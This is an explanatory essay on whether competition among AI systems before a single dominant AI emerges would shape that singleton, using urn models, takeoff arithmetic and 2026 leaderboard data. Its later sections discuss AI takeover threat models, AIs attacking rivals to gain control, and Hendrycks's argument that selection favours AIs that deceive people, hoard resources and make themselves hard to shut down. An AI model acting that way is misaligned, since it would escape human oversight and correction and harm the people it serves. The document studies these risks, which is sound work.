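# How Rivalry Between AI Systems Could Shape a Single Dominant One

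## What is a singleton, and why might the time before it matter?

A singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making agency stands at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in the early 2000s, and writers on advanced artificial intelligence adopted it for one possible outcome of the competition to build such systems, in which a single AI, or a single group that commands AI, becomes too powerful for anyone else to challenge. Most of this writing is about how a singleton might arise or whether its goals would be good. Another question is whether the time before a singleton matters. If several powerful AI systems compete, bargain and learn from one another for some time before one of them wins, that period might affect what the winner wants and how it behaves, or much the same singleton might emerge anyway.

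### The basic terms

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the agency at the top of a singleton by two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. It must have these powers over everyone within reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were close enough to interfere.

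Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human). Some of the routes he describes involve no takeover. Advanced cultures might all come to accept the same basic values, in which case he counts the cultures and their shared values together as one agency. Or a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another might spread until the holdouts find it in their interest to join. A singleton can contain many different independent agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does now, and it can be good, bad or neutral. Every version can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race that no participant wants.

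Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. His main historical evidence is the long growth in the scale of social organisation, from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to nation states and international bodies. This is a loose extrapolation, since the trend could stop at three or four large blocs, and he treats the question as open. His account of what a singleton would lack is stronger. Today a state with ruinous institutions may fall behind its competitors, be invaded, lose people to emigration or adopt better ideas from abroad. A bad singleton would have no competitors, no foreign country for people to move to and no outside example to learn from. It would have to correct its original faults from within, which is the basic reason to care how it acquired them.

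A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world. By the definition in EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have sufficed in the year 1000 might not suffice today. Taking control may also require much more than the power to destroy, because a party that can ruin its rivals but cannot withstand their attacks does not control them. A party that has the advantage might not use it. In *Singletons Rule OK* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a technology "winner-take-all" if it tends to give some local party the option of becoming a singleton, but he leaves open whether the party would take that option and what it would do afterwards. A singleton could also form without such an advantage, for example if states created one by treaty.

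*Path dependence* is the property of a process whose final state depends on the order and content of earlier events. In *Path Dependence*, the political scientist Scott Page (2006) distinguishes two forms of it, because he found the term so overused that it had come to mean little more than "history matters". A process has outcome dependence if what happens in one period depends on what happened before, and equilibrium dependence if the long-run pattern depends on what happened before. In the American expansion westward, for example, which regions gained people in 1852 depended on where people had moved in the three years before, but settlers would probably have reached California even without the gold strike. Similarly, evidence that rivalry changes next year's AI systems is evidence of outcome dependence, but it does not show that rivalry changes the singleton.

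*Lock-in* is the point at which a range of possible futures narrows. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say that a feature of the long-run future locks in at a given time if how it will turn out is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities left that have more than a trivial probability. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. In *global value lock-in*, the feature is what powerful actors want. They might adopt any of many values beforehand, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set, and none is at all likely to adopt one from outside it.

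Lock-in can happen without a singleton. If independent groups sent colonists into space in many directions, coordination among them might become permanently impossible, and the three authors count that lasting absence of a singleton as a lock-in. A singleton can also exist without locking in much, since a democratic one could leave most of its future open. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) stresses that lock-in comes in degrees, because no sharp line separates "notable" uncertainty from the ordinary kind. Its example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after someone builds superintelligence that does what its makers intend. Either country's form of government might change beyond recognition over the following centuries, but which country won could still affect how good the future turns out to be.

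### The argument in four steps

A *contender* is an AI system, or a developer together with its system, that could become a singleton or help form one.

1. Several contenders of comparable power interact for a time before any of them dominates. Call this the period of rivalry.
2. The interaction changes the contenders' traits, or it changes which of them wins.
3. One system or coalition then comes to dominate.
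4. The dominant party keeps the traits it has at that point.

If all four hold, the singleton's character depends in part on the rivalry that came before it. "Traits" here include what the system wants for its own sake, the promises it has made, the threats it has committed to carrying out, and how it habitually treats weaker parties.

The "or" in premise 2 separates two possibilities. Rivalry might change a contender, as years of hard bargaining can change a firm. Or it might leave every contender as it was, so that the singleton is different only because another contender won. A small accident could be enough to change the winner. Shulman (2011), comparing an AI arms race with the nuclear one, argued that small differences in research progress could produce massive military disparities.

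Premise 4 is stronger than it needs to be. The American and Chinese example shows that a winner's initial traits can have a lasting effect even if they later change greatly, as long as the direction of that change depends on where they started.

People who reject the conclusion dispute different steps of the argument. Yudkowsky's early position casts doubt on premise 1. In a passage reproduced in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he expects a fast, local jump in capability "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades", after which one system is far smarter than anything else around. Contenders that coexist for only hours can hardly shape one another. But in *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky allowed for binding agreements made before the jump and enforced by source code inspection or continuous monitoring, so even on his view, dealings among the contenders might have lasting effects.

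*AGI and Lock-in* raises a challenge to premise 2 in its caveats. It considers a case where developers can easily and stably give an AI any goal, and where AI systems are equally good at acquiring money, security and other useful things whatever they ultimately want. Hardly any values would then outcompete others, because no set of values would confer an advantage. This would remove selection between values, which is a large part of the premise, but it would not remove luck or stop two contenders from striking a bargain that changed what each of them pursued. To reject the premise outright, a critic would need a further claim, for instance that the winner is certain in advance and that nothing the others do can influence it.

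Premise 3 is false if no winner ever emerges. Raemon and Dakara, in *Multipolar Scenarios*, call a scenario "multipolar" if no single AI or agent takes over the world. Anyone who expects such a world to last should reject the premise.

There are two different objections to premise 4. One is that the far future will always be unpredictable, so no trait lasts. The other is that moral reflection will lead every sufficiently thoughtful civilisation to the same goals, so the singleton would end up with them whatever its early traits were. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman find permanent unpredictability unlikely, but grant that there is a reasonable case for convergence. *Persistent Path-Dependence* addresses a broader worry, that the effects of anything people do now will "wash out" over long enough periods. It sets three conditions for an effect that does not wash out: it could easily have failed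 to occur, it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it changes the expected value of the future in a predictable direction.

Another view fits none of these categories. Some people expect Darwinian pressure to push intelligent life towards maximal reproductive fitness whatever anyone does. A person could believe that, expect the process to end in a singleton, and accept all four premises. Rivalry would then shape the winner thoroughly, but it would shape every possible winner in the same way, so the particular events of the competition would hardly matter.

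The argument assumes that the balance of power among AI systems eventually ends (premise 3), since otherwise there would be no singleton to shape. It therefore does not imply that a world of many AI systems would be stable. A person can expect the period of rivalry to be short, violent and unstable, and still believe that it determines what kind of singleton follows.

### Three urns

Pólya's urn, which dates from the 1920s, is a standard mathematical model for studying whether early accidents have lasting effects. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. A ball is drawn at random and returned together with another of the same colour, and this is repeated without end. The colours can stand for anything that comes in rival versions, such as two developers' AI systems or two ways of bargaining.

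The share of red balls eventually settles at a random value, which *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* singles out as the urn's remarkable property. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

Now suppose the first three draws are all red. The chance of this is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or one in four, and it leaves four red balls and one blue. In this urn the expected share after the next draw always equals the present share. With *r* red and *b* blue balls, the calculation is

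r/(r+b) × (r+1)/(r+b+1) + b/(r+b) × r/(r+b+1) = r/(r+b).

The same holds for every later draw, so the three reds have raised the expected final share of red from 0.5 to 0.8. Blue still has a one in sixteen chance of ending up with the majority. The same three draws would have much less effect in an urn that already held many balls. If it had started with 50 of each colour, they would have left 53 reds out of 103 and raised the expected final share only to about 0.515.

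Page points out that in Pólya's urn, the order of past draws makes no difference once the number of each color is fixed. Three reds and then a blue have the same probability as a blue and then three reds (one in twenty), and both leave the same urn. By Page's strict definition, the outcome depends on history but not on the path. Early draws matter more only because they change the odds of all the draws that follow.

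Making the chance of drawing a colour proportional to the square of its count is a small change to the rule, but it changes the result completely. After three early reds the counts are four and one, so the odds on the next draw are 16 to 1 in favour of red. From there, there is roughly a 76 percent chance that blue is never drawn, and blue goes on to win in fewer than one run in a hundred. Starting from one ball of each colour, there is about a 54 percent chance that whichever colour is drawn first is also drawn every time after that.

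In this version one colour is certain to take all but finitely many of the draws. A theorem in *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) gives the exact condition for such a monopoly. If a colour with *j* balls has pull F(j), a monopoly is certain when the sum of 1/F(j) over all *j* is finite, and has probability zero otherwise. To see why, imagine that each colour grows on its own clock and waits 1/F(j) on average for its next ball. With squares the average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which have a finite sum. One colour therefore reaches infinitely many balls in a finite time, while the other still has finitely many. With the plain Pólya rule the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, whose sum grows without limit, so neither colour gains a monopoly.

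Accidents also matter for longer under the squared rule. From 53 red and 50 blue, red has about a 70 percent chance of taking everything, so its expected final share is 0.70, against 0.515 in Pólya's urn. Larger leads are even safer. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) proves that, for every power above 1, a colour with a clear majority in an already large urn will, with very high probability, never fall far below that share.

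In the last urn, each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour. Three early reds therefore leave one red ball and four blue, so the next draw favours blue by four to one, and each blue draw adds a red. By the time the urn holds a hundred balls, the expected share of red is back within a thousandth of one half. The numbers tend to even out like this whenever the feedback is negative, according to *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018).

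Each urn corresponds to a different account of where a singleton's character comes from. Pólya's urn models lasting influence and best fits a singleton formed by agreement, where each party's say in the common goals reflects its standing at the time of the deal. In the squared urn, one colour is certain to win, but which one is left to chance, roughly as in Shulman's arms race. Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code may belong here too, since each new follower gives the holdouts more reason to join, and an early lead in followers could decide between two competing codes. The urn that adds the opposite colour models early influence washing out. Its colours make more sense as traits than as contenders, because two contenders held at half each would never produce a singleton. An example would be a readiness to make threats that becomes less useful as it spreads.

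Economists reached these models by studying technology and trade. Paul David's 1985 account of the QWERTY keyboard is the usual starting point for the idea that minor early events can fix a standard for generations. *Vertex-reinforced random walk on Z visits finitely many states* recounts that W. Brian Arthur and colleagues used urn models in the 1980s to describe how industries grow and how market shares settle randomly. Economists came to call the random limit "lock-in" and usually explained it by increasing returns, meaning that the more people choose something, the more others gain by choosing it too.

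Page shows that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for lasting influence. One of his counterexamples starts with an urn holding one maroon ball and two brown. Drawing maroon adds one ball of each colour, while drawing brown in period *t* adds 2 to the power *t* brown balls. Both colours have increasing returns, because each becomes more likely after it is drawn, but brown's share of the urn always approaches 100%. This illustrates the Darwinian view, in which a trait with a large enough built-in advantage always wins and early events affect only how soon.

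He also sets a demanding standard for claims that history matters in the long run. Under the ergodic theorem, a process has only one long-run pattern, whatever its past, if it has a finite number of states, follows fixed rules and can get from any state to any other, however unlikely the route. Early events can have a permanent effect only if one of those conditions fails. *Path Dependence: A Foundational Concept for Historical Social Science* describes random processes that allow such effects as "non-ergodic".

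A singleton may well break the last condition, because the first of Bostrom's two powers, the power to prevent any threat to its supremacy, would let it prevent other outcomes. So the case for a permanent effect rests largely on premise 4. We can't tell from the urns whether real AI systems behave like any of them, because that depends on how contenders gain ground and how they change one another.

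### Where the idea came from

No one text founded the argument. Its parts turn up over some twenty years in works that were mostly about something else.

The earliest near-complete version of this idea appears in a digression, titled "Detour", in Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Bostrom fears that unchecked competition among uploaded minds and AI systems might eliminate beings who care about love, art and play, whom he calls eudaemonic agents, and he argues that only a singleton could prevent this. A country that gave up some output to protect such agents would lose ground to countries that did not, so selection would continue between countries. In the digression, he considers what would happen if things came to open war. The sides would probably not divide neatly into eudaemonic agents and the rest. Shifting alliances would compete for unaffiliated individuals, and some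 eudaemonic agents might negotiate good terms with the coalition that eventually won. If advanced minds could commit themselves permanently and prove it, perhaps by letting others scan their motives, those terms would survive the victory. The winning alliance would then be a kind of singleton, bound by deals it had made while it still needed allies.

Bostrom outlines all four premises. The whole argument depends on the assumption about permanent commitment, however, and he offers little support for it beyond remarking that it might be possible. He also had no interest in using the rivalry, which he called costly and risky, and preferred to create a singleton directly.

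Four years later, in late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI on the blog Overcoming Bias. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they dealt mainly with how suddenly AI might advance, but Hanson also worried about the effects of expecting a single winner. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Total Tech Wars*, summarises his post of 29 November as arguing that if people believe AI will be a big win for its developers and a big loss for everyone else, that belief can itself bring on a total war between development groups. Yudkowsky replied in *Singletons Rule OK* that whether a technology is winner-take-all is a fact about the technology and carries no moral stance. He found a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent", because agents able to attack one another would waste the universe's resources on defence and on the race to seize more.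 Hanson answered in the comments that a project which announced its AI would take over the world could provoke serious conflict even if the AI turned out to be incapable of it. If he is right, contenders who expect a singleton could come into conflict even if one never forms.

By 2020, researchers were studying interactions between AI systems as a subject in its own right. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, set out a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict involving advanced AI. Clifton grants that a single dominant actor would, at first sight, make conflict less likely, "at least after that actor has achieved dominance". Much of the agenda concerns the time before then, including commitment races, in which each side hurries to bind itself to a demand or a threat before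 the other can. Clifton also asks whether engineers will have to make certain choices early so that AI systems can later deal with one another by reading each other's code.

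## Will rivalry between AI systems last long enough to matter?

Yudkowsky expected one system to leave the rest behind so quickly because he thought an AI would eventually begin to improve itself. Human researchers have built better computers for decades while their own brains stayed much the same. When an AI does the research, each improvement also improves the researcher, so the next one may come sooner. A project that reached this stage a few weeks before anyone else could complete many rounds of improvement while its rivals were still preparing their first. It would gain little from trading ideas with them, since it would soon surpass them at anything they could teach it. On this view, everything important happens inside one system, and that system's eventual goals depend on how its makers designed it.

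One project could outrun its rivals even if the jump to superintelligence took months rather than hours. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example in *The Polarity Problem* from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. One project has a six-month lead, and going from human-level AI to strong superintelligence takes a year. People drive most of the progress for the first nine months, then the AI mainly improves itself during a fast final stage of three months. The leader finishes in month 12, while its rival, which started in month 6, reaches the fast stage only in month 15.

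Hanson, on the other side of the 2008 debate, expected progress to come from many modest advances by many teams. Projects sell, publish and leak their findings, so each grows largely through the discoveries of others. A project that cut itself off would have only its own ideas with which to compete against everyone else's combined. The whole economy might therefore speed up without any one team pulling far ahead.

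### What a three-month lead is worth

If two projects' capabilities both double every *d* months and one project is *L* months behind, the leader has had L/d extra doublings and is 2^(L/d) times as capable as its rival. With a three-month lag, the leader is 1.4 times as capable if doubling takes six months, 8 times if it takes one month, and about 8,000 times if it takes a week.

This ratio stays the same for as long as the doubling time does. Two projects whose capability doubles every six months and that start three months apart will still differ by a factor of 1.4 after ten years. If both projects follow the same accelerating path, the follower stays three months behind, but those three months contain more and more doublings, so the ratio grows. Diminishing returns shrink the ratio. If capability grew from zero by an equal amount each month, a project with a three-month lead would be ahead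 by a factor of 1.33 at the end of the first year and 1.05 at the end of the fifth.

For Yudkowsky's outcome, then, the doubling time has to fall well below the lag. Early estimates of hours or weeks made most sense for a mind running at something like a processor's clock speed, billions of steps a second. Present language models produce a few thousand word fragments a second at most, and developers have to train them first. If training a new generation takes three to six months, a three-month lead is worth one generation at best, however quickly the AI thinks of improvements. New chips and power supplies also take months or years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added training runs to its simulation of AI progress in 2026, and very fast takeoffs became less likely as a result. ("Takeoff" is the usual word for the climb from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.)

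The evidence is indirect but mostly points to diminishing returns. Each equal reduction in a model's error has required multiplying the training resources. Algorithms have also improved steadily while funding and the number of researchers grew rapidly, so keeping up the same pace may have taken ever more effort.

However, some improvements don't need a new training run. Writing for Forethought in November 2026, James Tillman describes models that keep getting better when they use far more computation on a task than they did in training. If that continues to work at 100 or 10,000 times the training amount, a developer could put that much computation into one valuable problem, such as finding a more efficient way to train AI. The leader could then pull further ahead between generations of models. Tillman thinks that developers began to master this kind of scaling only within the past year,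 and perhaps only in some domains.

### From a lead to control

Even an 8,000-fold advantage in capability is not control of the world. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat the step between the two as a contest of timetables. Two AIs go through takeoffs of equal length. The leader then needs some time to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival. The laggard, which started later, needs time to prepare a defence, and a finished defence always works. One AI is left standing if

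attack time < lag + defence time.

The length of the takeoff is left out because it delays both sides equally. In one of their examples, the lag averages 60 units of time (say, days), an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3, and the leader is almost certain to win. In another, the lag is 15, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3. With modest uncertainty about each number, the leader's chance of winning is then about 0.3 percent. The numbers in both examples are illustrative, since nobody knows the real values.

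The two philosophers argue provisionally that attacks will be quicker than both defences and the lag. In cybersecurity, an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, and a defender with few resources will miss most of them. A defender who can find nearly all the flaws is in a much better position, so the balance may shift as both sides invest more. AI may help defenders find them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and that OpenAI had limited the model to approved security customers.

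Bostrom thought that a takeoff which starts slowly and then speeds up would favour the leader. In the timetable model, the shape of the takeoff makes no difference, but only because an attack takes the same time and a defence works equally well however unequal the two AIs are. That is hard to believe when the attacker is thousands of times as capable as its target. If greater capability lets an AI attack faster or break a finished defence, the doubling-time calculation matters again. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave open whether it does.

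The paper then lets the leader choose whether to attack. If the leader values victory at 100, peace at 50 and a failed attack at 0, it should attack when it thinks its chance of success is above 50 percent. If a failed attack would leave it at 45, because its rivals would neither retaliate nor stop trading with it, a 10 percent chance is enough. Rivalry therefore lasts longer when a failed attack would leave the leader much worse off.

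Rivalry also lasts longer where there are many contenders, because an attacker must defeat all of them. If it has a 90 percent chance against each rival and the results are independent, its chance of beating all of them is 59 percent with five rivals and 35 percent with ten. These figures may be too low if the rivals all run the same software, since a single flaw might expose them all. But rivals who see one party pulling ahead have a reason to combine against it, as European states did against powers that tried to dominate the continent. A leader that could beat each rival separately might lose to an alliance.

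Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mostly leave out such dealings. They assume the AIs will not bargain, because a leader could accept concessions and attack anyway. They also find that an AI unsure whether it is ahead will tend to defend, since a stronger rival might strike first.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A contender might also come to dominate without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers what happens when a country can turn output directly into more workers, in the form of AI systems and robots. More output then means more labour, which means still more output, and the growth rate itself rises with the size of the economy. His graphs use the equation

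Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is starting output and *k* sets the speed. Take two economies with starting outputs of 1 and 0.8, and set *k* to 1. The larger is ahead by a factor of 1.25 at the start, 1.5 at time 0.5, 3.5 at time 0.9 and 26 at time 0.99. Physical limits would stop growth before the equation reached infinity at time 1, but by then the smaller economy might hardly count.

Trade changes the calculation, because countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States produces about a quarter, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson thinks an AI lead could raise the American share above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a comparable gain would take the American share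 to about 70 percent.

Davidson's main doubt is that the leading country has to discover new technology, while others can imitate, buy or steal it. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, and American AI companies would compete to sell them advice. The new robots would then be built largely abroad, by people and machines that could go on to build more. Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading, and that the most likely case is an American-led bloc that shuts out authoritarian countries. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects secrets to be much easier to keep once AI does the research, because no human employee would know them. On that view, a head start of years would certainly be enough, and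 a few months might be.

A single company would find it harder to overtake the rest of the world. Davidson imagines one that has a monopoly on frontier AI, $1 trillion of machinery and nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. To overtake it, the company would have to double its machinery every month, since nine doublings make $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that each doubling would take about a year after AGI, which would leave the company with only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later added that a burst of software progress beyond AGI could make monthly doubling more plausible.

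Claiming resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system while it was ahead could stay ahead even after its technology stopped improving. In a Forethought podcast of November 2026, Davidson and Avi Parrack discussed whether the United States could keep its rivals out of space. Once SpaceX's Starship rocket is in service, the United States might have around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity.

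### The contenders in late 2026

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the capabilities index kept by the research institute Epoch AI for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (July 2026), the leader had changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model had led for about seven weeks. AI Central's *A week of new models* reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were tied in April 2026 on another index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, until OpenAI's GPT-5.5 moved three points ahead. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

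Chinese developers are further behind. By Epoch AI's measure, their models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven on average. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found on 3 December that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that a public American model had reached 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

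Other measures give very different gaps. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported in October on a comparison of scores on one benchmark, 81.1 against 83.4, which shows little about how many months separate DeepSeek from its US rivals. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, from June, cites an analysis that put Chinese models four to six months behind on published tests and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions, which suggests that the models were trained to some extent to do well on the published tests. For cyber abilities, which bear most directly on attack and defence, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag of open-weight models at six to seven months. About half a year is a fair overall estimate, though Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November that chip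 restrictions and tighter protection of American models could widen the gap to nine months.

The table applies the doubling-time formula to seven weeks, three months and seven months.

| Lag | Doubling every six months | Doubling every month | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.2 | 3 | 128 |
| 3 months | 1.4 | 8 | about 8,000 |
| 7 months | 2.2 | 128 | over a billion |

With slow doubling, none of today's gaps amounts to much. With weekly doubling, even seven weeks might decide the contest.

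Public scores can understate a lead, because developers may use models internally before announcing them. Anthropic was using its Mythos Preview model internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, six weeks later, which is nearly as long as the median model stays on top. A lead can also come from computing power. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from December 2026, puts US computing power at roughly 16 times China's, so even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run many more copies.

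Theft and imitation help trailing developers catch up. According to AI Central, an unauthorised group used a contractor's credentials to access Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, although using a model falls far short of stealing it. Later in April, a White House memo accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. The AI Futures Project judged in 2026 that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was yet secure against current AI agents.

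How soon the doubling time might fall depends largely on how much AI research AI can do. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated in 2026 that AI let programmers at the leading companies work about twice as fast. Anthropic's staff estimated in an April survey that they worked four times as fast, while an earlier study by the testing organisation METR found gains of only 4 to 20 percent, which METR believed was an underestimate. Kokotajlo expects the excess over normal speed to double every five months. A company at twice normal speed would then reach 20 times, his threshold for fully automated coding, in about 21 months. A rival seven months behind would now be working at about 1.4 times normal speed, so the leader has a useful advantage but far from a decisive one.

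AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group later shortened its forecasts slightly further. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts slower progress, and warns that changing one uncertain parameter in the AI Futures Project's earlier model could move its date from 2028 to 2049. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Clark writes that he has reluctantly come to expect the whole research process to be automated.

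Forecasts of what happens after coding is automated are much less certain. One member of the AI Futures Project thinks it quite unlikely that going from there to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything will take five years or more, once AI also speeds up chip production. He also sees a substantial chance that unforeseen bottlenecks will make it take at least six months. All the group's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Epoch AI's index, one check on whether the acceleration has begun, has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. In the AI Futures Project's model, a straight line on that index corresponds to steady exponential growth, which would leave the leader's advantage about the same.

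### If the rivalry is short, long or already under way

If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the contenders will have little time to change one another once it starts. But when the lead changes every few weeks, the timing of the takeoff may decide who wins. The winner's character would then depend on how the contenders already differed and on any promises they had made.

A longer rivalry has more time to shape the AI systems, but it also makes a singleton less likely, because small gaps, easy copying, strong defences and alliances against the leader all prolong the contest by making it harder for anyone to win. The argument depends on a long rivalry that still ends in a singleton. Davidson's route, in which one country outgrows the others, could provide this, since the others would trade with that country and copy it for much of that time. A merger between contenders could also end a long rivalry,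 as could a late advantage such as control over access to space.

AI systems have been rivals in a weaker sense since at least February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took first place from GPT-4. Companies now adjust their models to win customers from one another, some train them on a competitor's outputs, and AI helps write the code for its successors. Even a one-week takeoff in 2028 would follow more than four years of this weaker rivalry.

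Whether those years matter depends on how much carries over from one generation of models to the next. According to AI Central, every OpenAI model in the GPT-5 series before GPT-5.5 was made by further training the same base model, and GPT-5.5 was the first since GPT-4.5 to start from a new one. A habit stored only in the old base would have been lost in GPT-5.5, but one that came from the training data or from what the company chose to reward could have persisted.

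## Which traits does competition between AI systems favour?

A habit that carries over from one generation of models to the next can also become more common through *selection*, when systems that have it survive, spread or are chosen by people more often than other systems. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet all three.

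AI systems differ in their goals, in how well they plan and in the limits their owners set. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. Developers can easily make one system resemble another by copying a model exactly, training it further or reusing its design and data for a new one. A system can also imitate another's behaviour.

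The traits that help an AI system spread depend on who or what is doing the selecting. Buyers want useful systems, but if they can't tell a correct answer from a pleasing one, flattery will spread along with competence. Developers build on whatever performed well and copy their rivals' successes. In a war, the losing side's systems may disappear whatever their other merits. AI systems can also affect their own survival. Hendrycks imagines one AI that is easy to switch off and another so embedded in daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. Operators will remove the easy one more readily, so over time more of the surviving systems will be hard to remove, even if no AI ever had survival as a goal. Once AI systems design their own successors, they will also do some of the selecting.

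### The case for selfish AI

Hendrycks expects the most influential AIs to be selfish. He uses the word roughly as biologists do, for behaviour that helps an agent spread at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. A cuckoo that lays its egg in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense.

He argues that competition pushes companies and armies to give AI more freedom, because anyone who insists on checking every decision falls behind. Among AIs with that freedom, those with looser constraints should do better. An agent that can break the law may seldom do so, but it has every option a law-abiding agent has and more. By the same reasoning, competition should favour AIs that deceive people when doing so helps them, accumulate resources and make themselves difficult to shut down.

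Extra options are not always an advantage, though. Customers, partners and regulators may refuse to deal with an agent they know would cheat them. The argument is strongest where others can't tell which agents have looser constraints, or where they must deal with those agents anyway.

Hendrycks thinks most of the mechanisms that lead animals to help one another would not lead AIs to help people. Reciprocity lasts only while each side has something to offer, and people might have little to offer AIs far more capable than themselves. Kin selection favours helping a relative when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the loss to the helper. AIs are much more closely related to one another than to humans, so kin selection would lead them to favour other AIs. Selection between groups would also work against people if AI-only teams outperformed mixed ones.

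Advanced AIs might instead reason their way to morality. This would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. Hendrycks grants that all three conditions may hold but would not stake humanity's future on them. If he is right about all this, rivalry could produce a singleton that deals fairly with other AIs but has no use for people.

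His historical evidence concerns transparency rather than selfishness. IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed rules that its engineers could inspect. The neural networks that replaced such programs are more capable and much harder to understand. Developers did give up transparency for performance, but this doesn't show that the resulting systems were selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) broadens the term further, counting an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret, because this reduces human control. A perfectly obedient AI could meet that definition. Competition plausibly favours selfishness in this broad sense, but we can infer little from that about what a singleton would want.

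In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks offers only verbal arguments, although evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models he could have applied.

### How fast a trait can spread

The simplest model of this kind is the replicator equation. If a share *x* of all AI systems has some trait, then

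dx/dt = x(f − f̄),

where *f* is the growth rate of systems with the trait and f̄ is the average growth rate of all systems. A trait therefore spreads whenever its bearers grow faster than average. If they grow faster than the other systems by a constant amount *s*, the equation becomes dx/dt = sx(1 − x). Growth is slow while the trait is rare, fastest when half of all systems have it, and slow again once nearly all of them do.

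If systems with a trait leave 2 percent more copies per generation than other systems, the odds of having the trait, x/(1 − x), rise by a factor of 1.02 each generation, where x is the share of systems that have it. A trait that starts in 1 percent of systems spreads as follows.

| Generations | Share with the trait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 6.8% |
| 200 | 35% |
| 232 | 50% |
| 300 | 79% |
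| 400 | 96.5% |

Suppose that one system becomes the singleton, and that every system is equally likely to be that one. The chance that the singleton has the trait is then the trait's share at that moment. It is 2.6 percent if the rivalry ends after 50 generations and 96.5 percent if it ends after 400. The effect of a delay also depends on when it happens. Twenty extra generations raise the chance from 1 to 1.5 percent at the start, but from 50 to 60 percent after the 232nd generation.

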